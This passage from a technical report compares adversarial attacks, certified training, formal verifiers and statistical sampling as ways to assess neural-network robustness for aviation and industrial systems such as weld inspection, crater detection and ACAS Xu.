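PGD would also find no violation if the requirement were y ≤ 2.5, which the network does satisfy. So the engineer can't tell from a failed attack whether the network is robust or the attack got stuck. But the highest output the attack reached is a real output, so in this example the maximum is at least 2. Linear bounds show that it is at most 3, which leaves only limits between 2 and 3 undecided.

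Engineers can measure how often attacks miss failures only where a complete verifier can prove or disprove the same properties. On the Airbus stress networks, the attacks found every unstable test point. This result is encouraging, but it is little evidence about networks too large for a complete verifier, where Khedher and colleagues recommend using attacks instead. The 2026 verification contest also included networks with hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks usually miss.

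Black-box attacks don't need the network's weights. ZOO (zeroth order optimization) estimates the gradient by moving each input value slightly up and down and comparing the outputs. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, this would take 301,056 runs of the network per step, so ZOO estimates the gradient for randomly chosen input values instead. A boundary attack needs even less information. It starts from an image that the network puts in a different class and moves it closer to the original while keeping it misclassified. Khedher and colleagues suggest using attacks with full access to the network to find weaknesses during development, and black-box attacks to imitate an outsider before deployment.

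### Gradient masking

For the improvement stage, Khedher and colleagues describe three kinds of defence. Developers can add noisy copies of the training data, change the classifier, or train it alongside a second network that generates disturbances. Their example of changing the classifier is gradient masking, which hides the gradient from attackers. They report no test of this defence, and other researchers had already shown that it gives a false sense of security.

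For example, suppose the small network's developers round both inputs to the nearest 0.1 before the first layer. The output now changes in steps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, and PGD fails from practically every starting point instead of a quarter of them. But the input (1, 0.1) still gives 2, so the network is no more robust than before. An attacker can get a usable gradient just by ignoring the rounding when calculating it.

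Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used this and related methods against nine defences accepted at one machine-learning conference. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. The new attacks broke six of these seven completely and the other partially.

Masking is a particular problem in this pipeline because the developers may return to the attack stage afterwards, and they would then pass the test because masking had weakened it. Running a black-box attack as well gives some protection. If it finds failures that PGD missed, the gradient is probably masked. Masking can't make a sound verifier give a false proof, because the verifier's bounds hold whether or not the gradient is informative.

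### Training for provable robustness

Training on disturbed inputs is a more reliable way to improve a network, but developers have to choose target outputs for those inputs. Ducoffe (2024) describes two options for the Airbus stress networks. One uses the correct output for the original input. The other moves the network's prediction for the disturbed input to the nearest permitted value. If the permitted range is 38 to 42 and the network predicts 45, the target becomes 42. The second option makes the network more stable without requiring a constant output throughout the region, but it doesn't guarantee stability.

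Certified training instead improves the network's worst guaranteed result over a whole box of inputs. Take a classifier with the margin

m = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

where a positive margin means that the answer is right. If each input can change by ε, the guaranteed margin is m − ε(|w₁| + |w₂|). Suppose the input is (1, 0.2) and ε is 0.3:

| Weights | Margin at the original input | Guaranteed margin |
|---|---|---|
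| w₁ = 1, w₂ = 4 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Ordinary training favours the larger margin of 1.8, but certified training leaves out x₂ to get the larger guarantee, because the signal from x₂ is smaller than the possible error. x₂ may still help with undisturbed inputs, so leaving it out can make the network less accurate.

This loss of accuracy is substantial for photographs. Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2024) reports about 80% for networks trained to withstand changes of 2/255 per pixel, and about 54% for changes of 8/255. For the best networks in the 2026 contest, only 66% and 35% of images were both correctly classified and provably robust at those two levels. A manufacturer would rarely accept such a loss for a camera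 system. The loss may be smaller for systems with only a few sensor inputs, but engineers would have to measure it for each application.

### Confiance.ai's work on industrial data

Khedher and colleagues left it to future work to apply their pipeline to real industrial cases. They also found that methods for time series are less advanced than those for images, which matters for equipment monitoring.

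Awadid and Robert, in *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, describe what Confiance.ai later used with industrial partners. They include formal evaluation as an option, but note that some models are too complex for it or have no formal specification. Their own process relies on testing:

1. The engineer states how much disturbance to allow and how far the model's performance may fall.
2. A tool applies the disturbance to the test data and measures the performance again.
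3. If the fall is within the limit, the model passes.
4. If it is slightly too large, the engineer reduces the disturbance until the model passes. If it is far too large, the evaluation ends.

Reducing the disturbance is a sensible way to find out how much the model can tolerate, but the original requirement still applies. If a camera can blur an image by three pixels and the model tolerates only two, the model fails that requirement.

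One of the tools, AIMOS, checks how a model's outputs change when an input changes in a known way. For instance, a flipped image of a symmetrical part should get the same verdict as the original, and engineers can check this without knowing the correct verdict. AIMOS can also imitate camera vibration, poor focus, electrical noise and lost rows of pixels, which are much closer to factory conditions than independent changes to every pixel.

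CEA-List, the CEA institute that develops AIMOS, reports using it at the car maker Renault to compare models that inspect photographs of rear-axle welds. *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge* describes a production line where cameras photograph each weld and a classifier marks it as normal or defective, with the aim of leaving fewer welds for an operator to inspect. The serious error for safety is passing a defective weld. Overall accuracy alone could hide an increase in such errors if the classifier also rejected fewer good welds.

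Awadid and Robert say that Confiance.ai tried the testing process on weld inspection, demand forecasting and visual inspection. The results are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how robust the models were. Feedback from the industrial partners led the programme to work on improving some of its tools, including AIMOS.

Confiance.ai continued to use formal methods. CEA-List's *PyRAT wins formal verification competition* lists Renault's weld images among PyRAT's applications. Lemesle and colleagues explain that they had to reduce the tool's memory use and add support for graphics processors to handle industrial images, for which even 224 by 224 pixels counted as small. Another French project, on driving models for the car maker Stellantis, had a similar experience. IRT SystemX's *Evaluating the robustness of driving models for the autonomous vehicle*, an interview about that work, describes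 formal verification as "still an open question" but reports significant progress in the practical work on robustness.

### MLEAP's comparison of methods

Airbus Protect (a safety and cybersecurity subsidiary of Airbus), LNE (France's national testing laboratory) and Numalis carried out MLEAP over two years. Their findings are advice to EASA and don't represent its official position.

In *MLEAP*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues (2024) compare three kinds of method. Empirical methods depend partly on human judgement and include field trials. Statistical methods calculate performance measures from test data, and formal methods include solvers and abstract interpretation. These terms differ from those of Awadid and Robert, who call testing with disturbed data "empirical".

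| What engineers want to assess | Empirical methods | Statistical methods | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the training process | Unsuitable | Suitable | Unsuitable |
| Stability of the trained or onboard model | Possible, with limited confidence | Suitable | Suitable |
| Bias and variance | Poorly suited | Suitable | Poorly suited |
| Robustness in corner cases | Useful for specific catastrophic scenarios | Suitable | Possible alongside statistics |
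| Relevance (which inputs matter most) | Expert judgement | Unsuitable | Suitable alongside expert judgement |
| Reachability (whether a system can enter a dangerous state) | Unsuitable | Unsuitable | Suitable |

These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. "Suitable" also covers very different kinds of evidence, such as statistical estimates of how often a model is unstable and formal proofs that rule out instability in a region.

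The consortium's interests may also have influenced the comparison. In the full report, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the consortium rates Saimple, made by its member Numalis, as the only tool able to analyse relevance formally. The consortium based its ratings partly on documentation and general knowledge, so they are weaker evidence than the results of a contest in which every tool gets the same problems.

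### Proofs for crater images

In one experiment, the consortium tested a classifier that looks for craters in 32-by-32-pixel images, as a spacecraft might when choosing a landing site. It used a modified version of the verifier ERAN to try to prove that the classifier's answers stay the same when every pixel changes slightly. For changes of one brightness level out of 255, it proved 1,129 of 1,312 images stable using zonotopes and 1,212 using polytopes. For changes of two levels, the totals fell to 72 and 157.

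At one level, zonotopes therefore left at least 83 stable images undecided because their bounds were too loose. The 100 images that polytopes also left undecided could be the result of loose bounds or instability. An attack, as in the second stage of the Confiance.ai pipeline, might have settled some of them.

The consortium then modelled two camera faults. Gamma radiation can leave a bright streak across an image, and light reflected inside the lens can leave a halo. The table shows the share of 1,228 evaluations in which the consortium proved the answer stable.

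| Fault and largest change in brightness | Class 1 | Class 2 | Both classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streak, 15 levels | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Streak, 135 levels | 94.0% | 60.6% | 80.6% |
| Streak, 255 levels | 67.5% | 24.6% | 50.3% |
| Halo, 1 level | 97.4% | 63.0% | 83.6% |
| Halo, 10 levels | 45.4% | 15.5% | 33.4% |

In half the cases, the pixels on the streak could take any value from black to white without changing the answer. A streak affects few pixels, so the verifier can handle much larger changes than when all 1,024 pixels vary. The results are also more useful to an engineer because they concern a known fault. But the proofs fix the position of the streak, whereas the consortium's operational design domain (ODD) allows any number of streaks anywhere in the image.

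The consortium attributes the difference between the classes to inadequate training on one of them. That is plausible, but looser bounds for that class could also explain the difference.

### Problems that testing revealed

The consortium also retrained the crater classifier after removing some of its training images. Accuracy was originally about 97% but varied by up to 20% as more images were removed. Just before one sharp drop, the consortium had mostly removed images of craters seen from directly above. Accuracy recovered after it also removed images of craters seen at an angle of about 30°. The classifier had apparently learned the two views as separate groups and did badly when one outnumbered the other. A proof about the finished network would not reveal this cause.

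A similar test on a heartbeat classifier is harder to interpret. The consortium had 50,000 recordings for each of five classes, and leaving out one from each class changed test accuracy by about 10% in either direction. Random variation between training runs seems a likelier explanation than the loss of so few recordings. Engineers could check this by retraining several times on identical data.

Stability analysis with Saimple also helped find errors in the heartbeat data. Several recordings with unstable classifications had the wrong label, and some lacked the sharp spike that marks a normal beat. Here the formal tool was useful for directing an expert's attention, though it didn't produce a safety proof.

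The difference between proof and testing was clearest for an aircraft dent detector, a version of YOLO with more than 21 million parameters. The consortium used Saimple to show that every detection in 48 images remained stable when the pixels in a patch around the dent could change by about one brightness level. Even for a patch of 50 by 50 pixels with one colour channel, this result covers 3²⁵⁰⁰ images, or about 10¹¹⁹³, far more than anyone could test. For larger changes, the bounds were too loose to be useful.

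The consortium then tested the detector on 522 images with blur, noise and extra brightness, and its performance fell sharply. Both results are correct, but the proof covers an enormous number of images that all look the same to a person, while the test used images of the kind a maintenance worker might take.

The two results also concern slightly different networks. To make verification faster, the consortium had replaced the detector's smooth activation function, SiLU, with LeakyReLU, whose graph is two straight lines. On a small test set, average precision for one class of dent rose from 52% to 80%, but for the other it fell from 67% to 15%. Engineers who change a network to make it easier to verify therefore have to check its performance again.

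Speech recognition for air traffic control was even harder to evaluate. The consortium used Saimple on a single recording and showed that two words would stay in the transcript at every noise level it could analyse before reaching the hardware's limit. It believed this was the first formal analysis of its kind. A different recogniser, tested on speakers with German, Swiss German and Swiss French accents, got about 90% of the words wrong, against a target of 10%. Checking training stability was impractical because one training run of the largest model would have taken an estimated 2,000 days on the project's server.

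The consortium argues that stability is almost automatic for the ACAS Xu networks because they are piecewise linear. This doesn't follow, since a piece can be very steep. The three-neuron network near the beginning of this report is also piecewise linear, and its output rises from 0 to 10 when its input changes by 0.01.

The consortium recommends statistical methods for the stability of training, formal methods for a trained model's response to normal inputs, and statistical or empirical methods for adverse conditions. Its experiments support this division for images and sound, but a verifier can also cover adverse conditions for systems with only a few inputs.

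### The case for certifying a failure rate

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) argue that regulators need a measurable limit on risk and that sampling is the practical way to check it. An authority would first set the acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of disturbances. The developer would then have to show, with a stated level of confidence, that the system's failure rate is no higher than δ.

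They give several reasons for preferring statistics to proof. Exact verification can take exponential time, and it needs the network's weights, which companies may not want to disclose. Sampling needs only inputs and outputs, so an outside body can repeat the test after every update. Sampling also produces a probability, which is how aviation authorities already describe acceptable risk. A proof that holds in some regions and is undecided in others doesn't provide one.

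Their method, RoMA, works around one input at a time:

1. It creates random disturbed versions of the input and runs the network on each.
2. For each version, it records the highest score that the network gives to a wrong class.
3. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, and transforms them if they don't.
4. It uses the fitted distribution to calculate the probability that a wrong class gets a score above a set threshold.

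An extension called gRoMA averages the results over many inputs and adds an error margin. Levy and Perl cite a comparison on ACAS Xu networks in which RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the exact probabilities. RoMA took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

They also propose dividing the permitted risk among causes according to how often each occurs. If glare is present 1% of the time and the system fails in one in 100 million of those cases, glare contributes 10⁻¹⁰ to the total risk. This could help engineers decide which disturbances need the most work.

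The error margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent tests, the probability that the true failure rate exceeds the observed rate by t or more is at most

e^(−2nt²).

Setting this equal to 0.01 for 99% confidence gives n ≈ 2.3/t². If no test fails, the engineer can also set the exact probability of that result, (1 − δ)ⁿ, equal to 0.01, which gives n ≈ 4.6/δ.

| Failure rate to rule out with 99% confidence | Tests needed with Hoeffding's inequality | Tests needed with the exact formula, if none fails |
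|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23,000 | 459 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 230 million | 46,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | 4.6 billion |

Levy and Perl suggest 10⁻⁹ per operating hour for a car's automatic emergency brake and point out that developers can calculate the sample size in advance, but don't give the result. At a million tests a second, the sample size from Hoeffding's inequality would take about 73,000 years to run, and the one from the exact formula would take 77 minutes. But the exact formula still needs 4.6 billion independent test cases, and many disturbed copies of one photograph aren't independent.

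The limit also applies per hour rather than per image, and a camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. If misreading one image could cause a failure, the permitted error rate per image would be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴, and even the exact formula would require about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ tests. The braking example contains no measured results, so it illustrates the procedure but does not show that a real system could pass.

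### The formal side's reply

RoMA can estimate very small probabilities from few samples because it extends the fitted curve beyond the data. Suppose 1,000 disturbed images give wrong-class scores with an average of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the failure threshold is 0.40. The threshold is six standard deviations above the average, so a normal distribution gives a failure probability of about 10⁻⁹. But if one disturbance in 100,000 falls in a narrow region where the network always fails, the true failure rate is about 10,000 times the estimate, and there is a 99% chance that none of the 1,000 samples falls in that region.

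Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss such a region and "falsely" certify an unsafe system. The comparison with exact probabilities doesn't remove this concern, because an error of one percentage point is small for an overall accuracy figure but ten million times as large as 10⁻⁹.

The main objection to this proposal is that sampling is unsuitable for reachability because that property needs strong guarantees. Galibert and colleagues had already made this point in their comparison. In the ACAS Xu study by Bak and Tran, for example, the backward search found collisions at speeds where millions of random simulations had found none.

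Random sampling also provides little evidence about deliberate attacks, since an attacker chooses the worst input. Levy and Perl exclude malicious inputs from their method, yet they present its certificate as evidence for Article 15 of the EU's AI Act. That article also covers cybersecurity, including adversarial examples, so the certificate could support only part of the case for compliance.

Some of their objections to formal methods are weaker than they suggest. They put the practical limit at a few thousand neurons, but verifiers have since proved or disproved selected properties of a network with 138 million parameters. An aircraft maker also normally has access to its own network's weights. Their objection about probabilities is stronger, because a proof can rule out failures in a region but can't show how often the system will operate outside it.

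Engineers can combine the two kinds of evidence in one calculation. If proofs rule out failures in part of the operating domain, the overall failure rate is

P = s × p,

where s is the share of operation outside the proved part and p is the failure rate there. To show that P is at most δ, engineers need to show only that p is at most δ/s. If no test fails, this takes about 4.6 × s/δ tests from the unproved part.

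Clavière and colleagues proved safety for 90.3% of the starting states in their collision-avoidance study. If all states are equally likely, s is about 0.1 and engineers would need about a tenth as many tests. But for intruders approaching from ahead on the left or right, the proofs covered only about 75% of states. If most real encounters began that way, s would be closer to 0.25 and engineers would need about a quarter as many tests. Calculating s therefore requires data on how often each situation occurs in service, which neither the verifier nor the test results can provide.
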